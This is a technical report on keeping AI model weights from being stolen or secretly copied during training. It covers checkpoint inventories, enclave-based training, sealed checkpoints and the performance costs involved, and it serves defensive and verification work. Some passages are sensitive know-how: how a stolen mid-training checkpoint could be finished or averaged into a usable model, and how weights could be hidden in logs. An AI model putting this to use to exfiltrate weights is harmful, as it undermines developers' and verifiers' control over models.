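RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights lists "additional (less secure) copies" among 38 ways an attacker might obtain the weights. Some copies are deliberate, such as backups and research teams' local copies, but the security staff either do not know about them or have not protected them properly. Others are kept by accident, such as checkpoints left over from training or a researcher's temporary copy that became permanent because everyone forgot about it.

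Its examples come from outside AI. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and a thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held records on 17.5 million people. These cases show that capable organisations lose track of files. A 2 TB model is harder to misplace than a spreadsheet, but AI developers make many more copies of their most valuable file than Uber had reason to make of its database.

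RAND was concerned with theft, but under an agreement, a forgotten copy also makes an honest developer's declaration false. If inspectors find an undeclared checkpoint in an old backup, the developer will say it forgot the file, as would a developer that hid it on purpose. A complete inventory made during the run makes that excuse less believable, so a verifier has reason to insist on one even though the developer writes it.

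RAND advises developers at its second security level and above to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. Its higher levels also restrict how people use the weights and how fast data can leave. Gathering the copies comes first because developers cannot restrict or monitor a copy they do not know about. Cursor's style of reinforcement learning conflicts with this advice because it depends on sending every new version of the weights to several sites.

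Official standards give developers little help with checkpoints. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a review by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards with the needs of AI training. It describes checkpoints as both the means of recovering a training run and "a portable copy of the model", and finds that the standards do not sufficiently cover who can access checkpoints or how to protect them from tampering. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

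NIST's draft, published five months later, covers data centres built for AI but does not fill this gap. It discusses checkpoints as a load on networks and storage and as a way to resume training after hardware failures, which it says can happen daily and sometimes hourly, but not as copies of the model that somebody could steal or keep. Guo and Tomlinson name model theft as a major threat and warn that insiders can take data out quickly. They also call for separate security requirements for raw data, "intermediate data" and AI models. A checkpoint from day 69 could fit either of the last two categories, and a developer that chose the one with weaker requirements could follow the draft while leaving most of its copies poorly protected.

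The draft may still be revised, as public comments closed only in September 2026. One recommendation that would already be useful to a verifier is to record the access and version history of data and models, to help trace where they came from and detect unusual behaviour. If that record covered every checkpoint and the developer could not edit it, it would provide most of an inventory.

### Finishing a half-trained model

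A checkpoint from the middle of training may be valuable even if the developer spent weeks improving the model afterward. How much work remains for someone who takes it depends on how the learning rate (the size of each step) changes over the run.

The older "cosine" schedule lowers the learning rate slowly along a curve from near the start of training to a planned end date. Many developers now use a warmup–stable–decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls to zero in a short final stage. During the constant stage, large steps keep the weights jumping around somewhat. The smaller steps in the final stage let them settle, and the model improves noticeably in a short time.

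The final stage can start from any checkpoint in the constant stage. Whenever the LLM-jp-4 team needed a finished model during its main run, it copied the current state, lowered the learning rate to zero on the copy, and let the main run continue unchanged. The final stage was about 3% as long as the run before it in the first phase, and 10% in the second. The team had first compared the new schedule with the cosine schedule on a smaller model. Over 500,000 steps, long final stages gave a lower loss and better results on Japanese and English tests than the cosine schedule did, and longer stages kept doing better across the range the team tried.

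Others use a longer finish. *Agaram 2.5B* used 13% of its tokens (fragments of text) for the final stage, and *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) gives 20% of the run as the common choice. Depending on the length of the finish, a checkpoint from day 45 of the example run would need between 1.5 and 11 days on the full cluster, or between 6 and 45 days on 256 accelerators. The result is roughly the model the developer would have had by planning a shorter run from the start.

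Someone with several checkpoints may be able to skip the final stage altogether. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show that averaging the weights of successive checkpoints has nearly the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Take four checkpoints, A, B, C and D, and write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the total change in the weights between each one and the next:

B = A + u₁
C = A + u₁ + u₂
D = A + u₁ + u₂ + u₃

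The average of the four is:

(A + B + C + D) / 4 = A + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

The later changes count for less, as they would if the learning rate had fallen linearly. The match is only approximate, because actually lowering the learning rate would also have altered the later changes themselves.

Tian and colleagues tested this on a model with 16.3 billion parameters that had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They trained two branches of it on 400 billion more tokens of high-quality data. One branch lowered the learning rate as usual. The other kept it constant, saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens, and averaged the most recent ones. The averaged model scored 63.95 across their tests and the conventional one 62.67. The experiment shows that someone who has a run of saved checkpoints can get the benefit of lowering the learning rate by simple arithmetic,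 without a training cluster. It does not show that averaging old checkpoints can replace further training, because both branches had the extra data. A window of 12 checkpoints was enough for strong results, which for the example model is 24 TB of weights.

A folder of old checkpoints is worth more than its best file alone. The optimiser's averages matter less than their size suggests, because someone with only the 2 TB of weights can start new averages from zero and continue training, though training will probably be unstable for a short period.

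### How much of the value comes after pretraining

A finished base model has been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning supplies most of what makes a model useful, copies from before day 70 are somewhat less appealing.

Public figures on reinforcement learning's share of training are patchy. *MiMo-V2.6* gives its cost as $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. At $2 per accelerator-hour, $2.6 million buys 1.3 million hours, or nearly 60% of the 2.2 million in the whole example run. At $11, the price *Checkmate* implicitly uses, it buys only about 11%. The 20 days assumed here are 22% of the run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to many small training runs and concludes that reinforcement learning should take a growing share as budgets rise. Some of those models have only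 20 million parameters, 50,000 times fewer than the example, so the upward trend is more believable than any particular percentage.

The growing share makes base models less useful as they stand, but it does not make them cheap to replace. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from later training alone. If that is right, one copy of that base model would have been a suitable starting point for every flagship of the period, for anyone who could match OpenAI's later training.

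It is less clear whether a thief could, but the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives some evidence. Cursor started with another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, and added further pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model's score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's internal coding benchmark and from 47.3 to 61.7 on the public Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, also public, it scored only slightly above the result Kimi's makers had reported. So a competent company can improve another developer's weights a great deal at the tasks it trains for, and much less at others.

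The table ranks the copies by how much work remains. An accelerator-day is one accelerator working for one day, and the whole run takes 92,160 of them.

| Copy | Training still needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model, day 90 | None | The developer's own model |
| Compressed version of it | None | Nearly the same model, on fewer chips |
| Reinforcement learning checkpoint, day 80 | None to use it, 10,240 accelerator-days to complete it | Most or all of the finished model's ability |
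| Finished base model, day 70 | 20,480 accelerator-days | Close to the finished model, given the same data and methods |
| Checkpoint from day 45 | About 1,500 to 11,500 accelerator-days, then 20,480 for reinforcement learning | A weaker model |
| Update files without a full copy | Not usable | None |

### When the window opens in practice

The point at which a copy becomes worth taking is different for a thief and for a developer.

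A thief has little reason to steal a model that is worse than one anybody can download. Suppose the best public model is about as good as the example model would be if someone finished it from its day-30 checkpoint. Thieves then have a reason to steal the example model from the end of day 30, and for at least 90 days, until the lock on day 121. A developer can estimate when its model becomes worth stealing by finishing a branch from time to time, as the LLM-jp-4 team did, and comparing it with public models, though each finished branch is one more complete model to protect.

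For a developer with hidden chips, the alternative to a hidden copy is to train the model again in secret. With 256 hidden accelerators, the whole run would take 360 days. A copy saves as much of that time as the original cluster had already put in. Since the hidden cluster is a quarter of the size, each day of official training saves four days of secret training:

days saved = day of the copy × 1,024 / number of hidden accelerators

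A checkpoint from day 45 saves 180 days. If a verifier thinks the other side may have 256 hidden accelerators and won't accept a head start of more than 30 days, the window opens after 7.5 days of training. With fewer hidden chips it opens earlier, because retraining would take longer and the copy would save more time. This date is rough, because the calculation treats all days of training as equally hard to replace and assumes that the developer could repeat the run without the original cluster. But it falls in the second week of the run, when few developers would consider the model finished enough to secure.

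Some training runs start from weights that are already worth copying, so they have no early period when a leak would be harmless. Cursor's run started from a strong model, and so did OpenAI's later flagships, according to SemiAnalysis. For such runs, the inventory also has to cover the earlier run that produced the starting weights.

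## Training inside enclaves from the first step

A hidden copy of the example model could be worth having from the second week of training, so a developer who wants to prevent hidden copies needs protection in place before the run starts. One way is to train entirely inside enclaves. The weights are then in plaintext only in protected memory, and the training program encrypts them before they go to a disk or another machine. Training still produces thousands of checkpoints, backups and update files, but they are useless without keys that go only to attested machines.

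Developers can already train models inside enclaves on a single machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports training a model with 41 billion parameters on eight B200 accelerators in confidential mode. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports doing the same with existing models of 31 and 70 billion parameters. Confidential mode slowed training by about 10% to 32%. The example run needs 128 machines of that size working together, which neither test attempted.

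### Preparing the software and the machines

The developer first builds an image, a single file containing the operating system, drivers, training program and settings. When a protected virtual machine starts from the image, the hardware records a hash of what the machine loads and includes this hash, called a measurement, in the attestation. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container design describe a ready-made base for this setup. The base combines protected virtual machines with common software for managing clusters.

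The main choice is how much to put in the image. Engineers change training code often, so they like to keep it in a shared folder that each machine reads after starting. The measurement then covers only the program that fetches the code. This mistake is easy to spot because the measurement stays the same when engineers change the training code.

The image also determines what can leave the enclave. A training program has to report its loss, and a test program has to return answers. An approved program could hide weights in those outputs. The 0.56 TB compressed version of the example model would fit in a log written at 217 kilobytes a second over the 30 days of testing. The program therefore needs a short list of permitted outputs with a size limit for each, and any log that grows faster than its limit should be explained.

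Next, the developer starts the virtual machines. On NVIDIA's hardware, each one runs on an Intel or AMD processor that can isolate a virtual machine and encrypt its memory, and it controls either one accelerator or a group of up to eight. The company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes a full confidential mode and a developer-tools mode for the accelerators. Full confidential mode turns off the performance counters because they could reveal what the chip is doing. Developer-tools mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, so an engineer trying to speed up a slow run may be tempted to use it. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that an accelerator in developer-tools mode reports that it is ready for work but fails attestation.

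### Checking attestation and releasing keys

Each machine now produces one attestation report from its processor and one from each accelerator. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, the eight-accelerator mode also includes four switches in the protected group, and NVIDIA says attestation covers them too. The example cluster would produce 128 processor reports, 1,024 accelerator reports and, on Hopper, 512 switch reports. A developer that checked only the processors would miss all the accelerators, which do the training, and this would be clear from the number of reports on file.

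The developer also has to decide what happens if a machine fails the check. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs run on an accelerator only after attestation succeeds. But according to NVIDIA's release notes, users can also set the accelerator's "ready" flag by hand. A start-up script that always sets the flag would let training begin on unchecked hardware. It is safer to give every machine the same start-up procedure and withhold the keys from machines that fail the check.

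A key service does this, like the key broker in Bartock and colleagues' example. The machines have no trained weights to unlock yet, but they need keys to read the training data, to communicate with each other and, later, to open checkpoints. The service releases these keys only to machines whose reports match its list of approved measurements and chips.

The important choice is who can change the list. If each of 128 machines starts about 250 times in 90 days, the cluster needs about 32,000 key releases. That is too many for people to approve individually, but they can approve each new image, preferably with two approvers from different organisations. A common shortcut is to accept any image the developer has signed. This lets engineers deploy a bug fix at night without waiting for approval, but it also lets anyone with the signing key approve a program that exports weights. An inspector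 can find the shortcut by checking whether the policy names a signing key instead of listing measurements. The inspector can also check the release log, because restarting the whole cluster should produce 128 releases, and a 129th points to an extra machine that someone should be able to explain.

### Creating the first weights and starting to train

The training program generates random initial weights inside the enclave. These weights aren't secret, but a file supplied by the developer might instead contain a trained model, which would already exist in plaintext elsewhere. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest having a secure processor write the random weights directly into the accelerator's memory rather than designing a test for whether supplied weights are random.

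The first loss shows whether the model really started from nothing. An untrained model gives every possible next fragment of text about the same probability. With a vocabulary of V fragments, its loss is:

L = −ln(1/V) = ln V

A language model with random weights starts training with a loss near the natural log of its vocabulary size, which is about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000. A trained model has a far lower loss, so a run that starts at 2 or 3 began with trained weights. The developer may have a good reason to start from trained weights, as Cursor did when it started from Kimi K2.5, but the enclave then protects only the improvements made inside it.

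Before training begins, the developer must decide how to split the model across the machines. In the example cluster, eight groups of 128 accelerators each hold a complete set of working weights. To save memory, the cluster keeps only one copy of the optimiser's state across all the groups, so each accelerator updates about a billion weights. It then sends the new values, about 2 GB, to the seven accelerators in other groups that use the same part of the model. Because those seven are in other machines, the whole 2 TB model crosses the network after every step.

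Leaving that traffic unencrypted is the most serious mistake a developer could make at this stage. Anyone who recorded a single step would have the complete model, without touching an enclave. Training would run normally, so to discover the problem an engineer would have to capture some traffic and try to read it.

### Sealed checkpoints

The disk of a protected virtual machine belongs to the host, the ordinary system underneath it. The host can read whatever the training program writes there, unless the program encrypts it first. The accelerator's confidential mode does not take care of this, and NVIDIA's white paper does not discuss checkpoints, so the developer has to build the sealing into the training program:

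1. Each accelerator sends its part of the training state to the virtual machine over an encrypted link.
2. The program creates a new random key and encrypts that part with it. It adds an authentication tag, a short code that reveals any later change to the file.
3. It encrypts the short key under the run's main key, which the key service releases only to attested machines.
4. It writes the encrypted file, the encrypted key and the number of the training step to ordinary storage.

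A full 14 TB checkpoint then consists of 128 sealed files of about 110 GB each. The developer can copy them to as many backup sites as it likes.

The developer has to decide which machines may open a sealed checkpoint. If each file can be opened only by the chip that wrote it, part of the model is lost whenever a machine breaks, and the example cluster has a failure about every two days. Letting any approved machine with approved software open every file is more practical. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a cluster can send out fast backups as long as only the same cluster can decrypt them.

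Sealing creates the risk of losing the key. If the main key is lost on day 60, 61,440 accelerator-days of work are lost with it. Engineers may therefore keep a plaintext checkpoint or a spare copy of the key for emergencies, and either one reopens the plaintext window. It is better to split the main key into, say, five shares, any three of which can restore it, and to have the holders enter them only into an attested machine.

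Plaintext weights usually compress somewhat, while properly encrypted data does not, so a developer can find forgotten plaintext copies by trying to compress the files in backup storage. To find a spare key, the developer can switch off the key service and ask its engineers to restore a checkpoint, which should be impossible without a spare. Both tests are better at finding careless mistakes than deliberate concealment, because a developer that is hiding a key can encrypt its spare copy of the weights and pretend that the recovery failed.

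In return, sealing makes disposal much easier. Nobody could be sure of finding every copy of the example run's 4,320 checkpoints. If they all depend on one main key that never left attested hardware, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten ones.

### Recovering after a failure

When a machine breaks, its replacement has to pass attestation and obtain the keys before it can load its part of the last checkpoint. The developer can keep attested spares ready, which costs money, or attest each replacement when it is needed, which leaves the rest of the cluster idle for longer. The likely mistake is that someone adds an unattested machine to the approved list to get a stopped run going again. The policy's change history will show the addition, provided that the person who made it cannot edit the history.

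Storage can also return an outdated checkpoint. The authentication tag detects alterations, but an unaltered file from day 40 still has a valid tag on day 60. The key service can prevent this by recording the latest step number and opening older files only with special approval. Without that check, engineers would first notice the problem when the loss rose suddenly after the restart.

A broken machine is less of a worry than in ordinary training. Its drives hold only sealed files, except for crash dumps, which the image should turn off or seal like checkpoints. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the hardware destroys its temporary keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the accelerator resets.

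### Post-training and tests

The rollout machines used in reinforcement learning can receive sealed updates and the keys to open them if they pass the same attestation. This works even in another company's data centre, because the developer no longer has to trust that company's administrators with plaintext. A good design keeps some work outside the enclave. For example, a program that the model writes as part of a task can run on an ordinary machine that has no keys and exchanges only text with the enclave.

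Verma and Drean report that their company, Tinfoil, helped with post-training of Kimi K2-Thinking and with interpretability tools inside enclaves, using Hopper accelerators. This is evidence that the software can be made to work, but it is little evidence of whether enclaves keep weights secret, because the model's weights were already public.

Interpretability research is poorly suited to enclaves because each change to a researcher's program produces a new measurement that somebody has to approve. The developer can offer a fixed set of tools that return limited results, or review new tools quickly. If it does neither, researchers will be tempted to copy a checkpoint to an ordinary server. Comparing the key log with the research can expose this. For example, if a team publishes results about the checkpoint from day 75, but no attested machine ever opened that checkpoint for the team, another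 copy exists.

### Handing the model to the approved chips

On day 121 the developer has a sealed checkpoint that only the training program can open, and wants a file that only the approved inference chips can run. A new key is better than the simplest method, giving the chips the training key, because the training key also opens every earlier checkpoint, including all the optimiser's data. A small conversion program, measured and approved like the others, opens the final checkpoint inside an enclave, keeps the 2 TB of working weights, compresses them if necessary and locks them to the approved chips under a new short key. The plaintext never leaves protected memory, and the developer never sees the new key.

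Inference software often needs the model in a different file format, and engineers are used to running a conversion script on whichever machine is free. Doing that here would leave the finished model in plaintext on an ordinary disk, undoing three months of care. To make this detectable, the approved conversion program can sign the hash of each file it produces, so that any file on the inference chips without such a signature is known to have come from somewhere else.

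### One training step through the hardware

In an ordinary machine, an accelerator reads data directly from the processor's memory. In confidential mode it cannot read the protected virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read. Everything in the bounce buffer is encrypted. One training step on NVIDIA's hardware goes like this:

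1. The virtual machine picks a batch of text, encrypts it and puts it in the bounce buffer. The accelerator fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own memory.
2. The virtual machine sends commands that tell the accelerator which calculations to run. There can be thousands of these in a step, and they are encrypted too.
3. The accelerators run the text through the model, reading plaintext weights from their own memory. Those in the same machine exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between accelerators.
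4. They work backwards through the model to find the gradients and combine them with the gradients from other machines.
5. Each accelerator updates its share of the weights, overwrites the old values and sends the new ones to the accelerators that need them.
6. The loss returns through the bounce buffer to the virtual machine, which writes it to the log.

The link between processor and accelerator uses AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and detects changes to it. Each message uses a new counter value, so the same data looks different each time and an attacker cannot replay an old message. According to NVIDIA's release notes, Hopper's eight-accelerator mode cannot replace its keys while running, and transfers fail once the counter values run out. Restarting the virtual machine creates new keys, and the example run already restarts about every nine hours.

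Hopper and Blackwell differ most in how they handle NVLink traffic. Hopper's eight-accelerator mode sends data over NVLink in plaintext, which NVIDIA says improves performance. Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts the data using dedicated hardware described in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Someone who tapped the connections inside a machine could therefore read the data sent between accelerators on Hopper, but would see only encrypted data on Blackwell. Verma and Drean point out that the switches connecting the accelerators are also among the trusted parts on Hopper but not on Blackwell.

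| Where the data is | Hopper, eight-accelerator mode | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between accelerators in one machine | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Accelerator's memory | Plaintext, with access control | Plaintext, with access control |
| Network between machines | Encrypted only if the developer arranges it | Encrypted only if the developer arranges it |
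| Disks and backups | Encrypted only if the developer arranges it | Encrypted only if the developer arranges it |

Blackwell's multi-accelerator protection is fairly new. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software still allowed only one B200 per protected virtual machine. NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight, the number Asad and Grunseid used.

### Whether accelerator memory is encrypted

Published accounts disagree about whether the accelerator's memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, though their paper measures speed and does not test security. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100, an early Blackwell chip, introduced memory encryption that the H100 lacked, but the paper did not test a B100 because no cloud company offered one in confidential mode. Verma and Drean say the memory is in plaintext, as does *CloakLM*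 (2026).

NVIDIA's white paper supports the view that data in the accelerator's memory is plaintext. For both Hopper and Blackwell, it describes encrypted data arriving through the bounce buffer, after which the accelerator transfers it to protected memory, decrypts it and then processes it. The encryption engines are on the paths in and out of the chip, and the paper mentions no step that re-encrypts data for storage in memory. Its loose phrase about keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories" may have caused the confusion. NVIDIA's release notes also support the plaintext view, since they mention encrypted memory traffic for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, but not for the B200.

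*CloakLM* attributes the difference to speed, because an accelerator has to read its weights very quickly on every pass through the model and encrypting its memory would slow each access too much. In large training chips, the memory is also inside the same package as the processor, so it is harder to tap than a wire on a circuit board.

An enclave therefore restricts access to the plaintext weights but does not eliminate them. The accelerators hold eight complete plaintext copies throughout the example run. Access control keeps the host's administrators from reaching these copies, but it does not restrain the approved training program or the accelerator's firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude sophisticated physical attacks from what the design is meant to stop. Encrypted memory would confine the plaintext to a smaller area but would not eliminate it, because the circuits that do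 the arithmetic need unencrypted numbers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, notes that NVIDIA's design is proprietary, which makes it hard for others to judge how well it protects the plaintext. Even if the procedure works, an outside verifier may not be able to rely on it.

### FlexHEG: encrypting weights whenever they leave the chip

NVIDIA's accelerators encrypt whatever leaves them, but the protected virtual machine can decrypt it, and the training program controls what happens to it next. Protecting the weights therefore depends on somebody approving the right program. Petrie and colleagues propose putting a rule about weights into the hardware. In their FlexHEG design, everything that enters or leaves the enclosure around an accelerator passes through a secure processor. Once a model has used more than a set amount of computation, the secure processor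 blocks its weights from leaving unless they are encrypted so that only other FlexHEG chips can decrypt them. The developer can further restrict decryption to particular chips. Changing the rule requires new firmware signed by several parties, for example five out of seven governments, so the developer cannot change it alone.

This nearly closes the plaintext window by design, but weights below the threshold can still leave in plaintext, so the threshold needs to be set carefully. If the rule took effect at 10% of the example run's computation, it would start on day 9, which is too late for the verifier considered earlier, who needed protection starting on day 7.5.

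The secure processor also cannot easily identify which outgoing data contains weights. People need to read the loss and the model's answers, so it cannot encrypt everything, and a malicious program could hide weights in those readable outputs. Petrie and colleagues want secure processors to keep a signed "receipt" for each calculation, so that the receipts together would trace a model back to its random starting weights. They acknowledge that this would be a significant software challenge and that some problems remain open, such as work done elsewhere that enters disguised as training data.

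Some of the hardware has improved since 2024. Petrie and colleagues worried about how much computing power it would take to encrypt the traffic between accelerators, and estimated roughly 3% of an H100's if the chip had no special circuits for it. Blackwell has those circuits. A tamper-responsive enclosure for accelerators is less certain. Companies already sell such enclosures for small cryptographic processors, but accelerators give off much more heat, and Petrie and colleagues did not know whether a determined state could get into even the best enclosures. They expected it to take several years to develop one for accelerators.

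### Ascend-CC: removing the host processor from the trusted parts

*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that requires trusting fewer parts than NVIDIA's, which depends on an Intel or AMD enclave as well as the accelerator. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack processor enclaves. Dhar and colleagues changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that only the accelerator has to be trusted and the host processor handles only encrypted data.

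The order of events makes this safe. When the accelerator starts, it derives its keys from a secret built into the chip and from a measurement of its firmware. The host copies the encrypted model into the accelerator's memory and sends a request to run it. The accelerator first cuts off the host's access to that memory, then checks the list of tasks the host has sent, and only then decrypts the weights in place. Without the check, a malicious host could include a task that copies weights into the results. When the model finishes, the accelerator encrypts the results before it lets the host read them.

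Ascend-CC does not close the plaintext window, because it protects a model only after the owner has prepared and encrypted the finished model in a trusted "clean room", where the weights are in plaintext. Dhar and colleagues tested it only for inference, with models of up to 13 billion parameters on accelerators with 32 GB of memory. They say that existing training programs would need no changes. But training, unlike inference, would output the weights as checkpoints, and Ascend-CC encrypts outputs with a key that the owner of the data holds. A developer training its own model on its own data would have that key and could decrypt every checkpoint. To prevent this, a key service outside the developer's control would have to hold the key.

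### What training across many machines still needs

Accelerators in an ordinary training cluster exchange data with other machines through a network card that reads their memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this because the card is not trusted. Asad and Grunseid explain that data must instead go from the accelerator to the processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the other accelerator, passing through a bounce buffer at each end. The virtual machine must also encrypt the data before sending it, because the host can read the memory that the virtual machine shares with the network card. In the example run, each accelerator receives about 14 GB of new weights this way after every step, in addition to gradients.

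The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) should remove the need for bounce buffers. It lets a protected virtual machine check a device's identity and settings and then accept it as part of the enclave. The device can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, over a link that encrypts the data in hardware. The processor and the device must both support TDISP, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its SEV-TIO. Asad and Grunseid expect that direct transfers between the accelerator and the network card could return, inside the protected area, if both devices supported TDISP.

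Blackwell accelerators are designed to work with TDISP, but in June 2026 TDISP was not yet available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested. Verma and Drean say that other parts of the system, including the Linux kernel, still need to support it. TDISP also protects data only as far as the network card, so traffic between machines needs its own encryption. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. If the network card does the encryption, it receives the plaintext first, so the key service would have to attest the cards as well.

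Larger protected machines reduce the problem. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the 72-accelerator Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first system to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing to a whole rack. The example run would fit in 15 such racks, so much more of its traffic would stay on links that the hardware encrypts. The racks would still have to exchange weights after every step, and the key service would still have to decide which racks belong to the run. It should issue a new network key whenever a rack joins or leaves, so that a rack the developer removes on day 20 cannot read weights sent over the network on day 21.

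## What enclave training costs

In tests that two companies published in June 2026, training all of a model's weights on one machine with eight accelerators took about 11% to 27% longer in confidential mode. The example run needs 128 such machines, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of confidential training on more than one, so anyone planning the run has to extrapolate.

### Measurements on one machine

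Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200s and ran each test on the same accelerators and disks, with confidential mode on and then off. They trained with Megatron, a widely used program for large models. Confidential mode lengthened a training step from 13.95 seconds to 15.8 for a dense model with 41 billion parameters, which uses every weight for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model of about the same size, which uses only some of its weights for each token, a step went from 2.16 seconds to 2.40. When they trained the dense model with FP8 arithmetic, which uses 1-byte numbers for much of the work, a step went from 14.5 seconds to 18.0.

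Verma and Drean tested fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, on machines with eight H200s or eight B300s. They did one run in each mode and took the median throughput, typically over 80 to 100 steps after a warm-up. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, lost 18% of its throughput with Gemma 4 31B on the H200s and 21% with Llama 3.3 70B on the B300s. LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, lost 32% and 30%, respectively.

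The two teams report different quantities. To compare them, convert the increase in step time into a loss of throughput:

throughput loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + increase in step time)

If a step takes 13% longer, throughput falls by about 12% (1 − 1/1.13). The gap between the two percentages grows with the slowdown, so a 21% loss of throughput means steps take 27% longer.

| Test | Accelerators | Longer steps | Lower throughput |
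|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model, 43 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 11% | 10% |
| Dense model, 41 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 13% | 12% |
| The same dense model with FP8 arithmetic | 8 B200s | 24% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 8 H200s | 22% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 8 B300s | 27% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | 42% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | 48% | 32% |

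The LoRA results are a poor guide to the example run, which updates every weight. The full fine-tuning results may somewhat overstate the overhead for pretraining. The Llama test used a recipe for SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and short texts give the accelerators less arithmetic to do per step. The difference between 18% and 21% means little because each mode was run only once and the models and accelerators also differ.

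Confidential.ai and Tinfoil both sell confidential computing, so they have a commercial reason to prefer low overhead figures. Tinfoil still published performance losses of up to 32% for training, and larger ones for running models with untuned software.

Earlier studies found much larger slowdowns. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, reported that training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an older language model. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for using several GPUs in one protected virtual machine, so the team imitated the protection by encrypting every message between GPUs in software. Hopper and Blackwell don't encrypt this traffic in software, so the results don't show how either performs. The study's remedy is still useful. Combining the gradients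 into fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to a factor of 3.03.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a single H100 that kept switching between models to answer requests. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because confidential mode slowed the loading of each model's weights. A training run loads its weights only when it starts or restarts, so this slowdown hardly affects it.

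### Why arithmetic is nearly free

Because the weights in the accelerator's memory are in plaintext, the arithmetic circuits work on them as usual. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured a large matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, at 99.8% of its normal speed on a B300. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03.

Commands that tell the accelerator what to calculate take longer to submit when they are encrypted. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one command to a single B200 took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and about 31 microseconds when all eight accelerators belonged to the same protected machine. Verma and Drean measured 26 microseconds instead of 7.4 on a B300. On Hopper, the time only doubled. They could not explain why the added delay on Blackwell jumps when a second accelerator is added, and suggested asking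 NVIDIA.

A training step can involve thousands of commands, but the processor can usually send the next ones while the accelerator is still working. If each operation lasts longer than it takes to submit a command, the accelerator never has to wait. Small operations finish sooner than that, leaving the accelerator idle until the next command arrives. Engineers can avoid this by recording a fixed sequence of commands as a CUDA graph, which the processor starts with a single command. In a test by Asad and Grunseid that imitated text generation, with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph and 4% longer with one.

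LoRA does badly in an enclave partly because it reduces the arithmetic in each step but needs nearly as many commands and exchanges between accelerators as full fine-tuning. The enclave's overhead therefore takes up a larger share of each step.

### Two explanations of the communication cost

When a model is split across accelerators, the accelerators must add up their partial results several times in every layer. The two teams measured similar slowdowns in these exchanges but explain them differently.

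Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between accelerators, and say it grows with the amount of data. In their tests on four B200s, the operation that adds up results ran at 156 gigabytes per second instead of 185. They describe this as a loss of about 10%, but it is about 16%.

Verma and Drean put more weight on a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange, regardless of message size. Their best evidence comes from Hopper, where the delay was 9 to 13 microseconds even though the links between accelerators are unencrypted. They conclude that link encryption cannot be the cause, and suspect setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Asad and Grunseid's own data shows a similar delay, with a very short message taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

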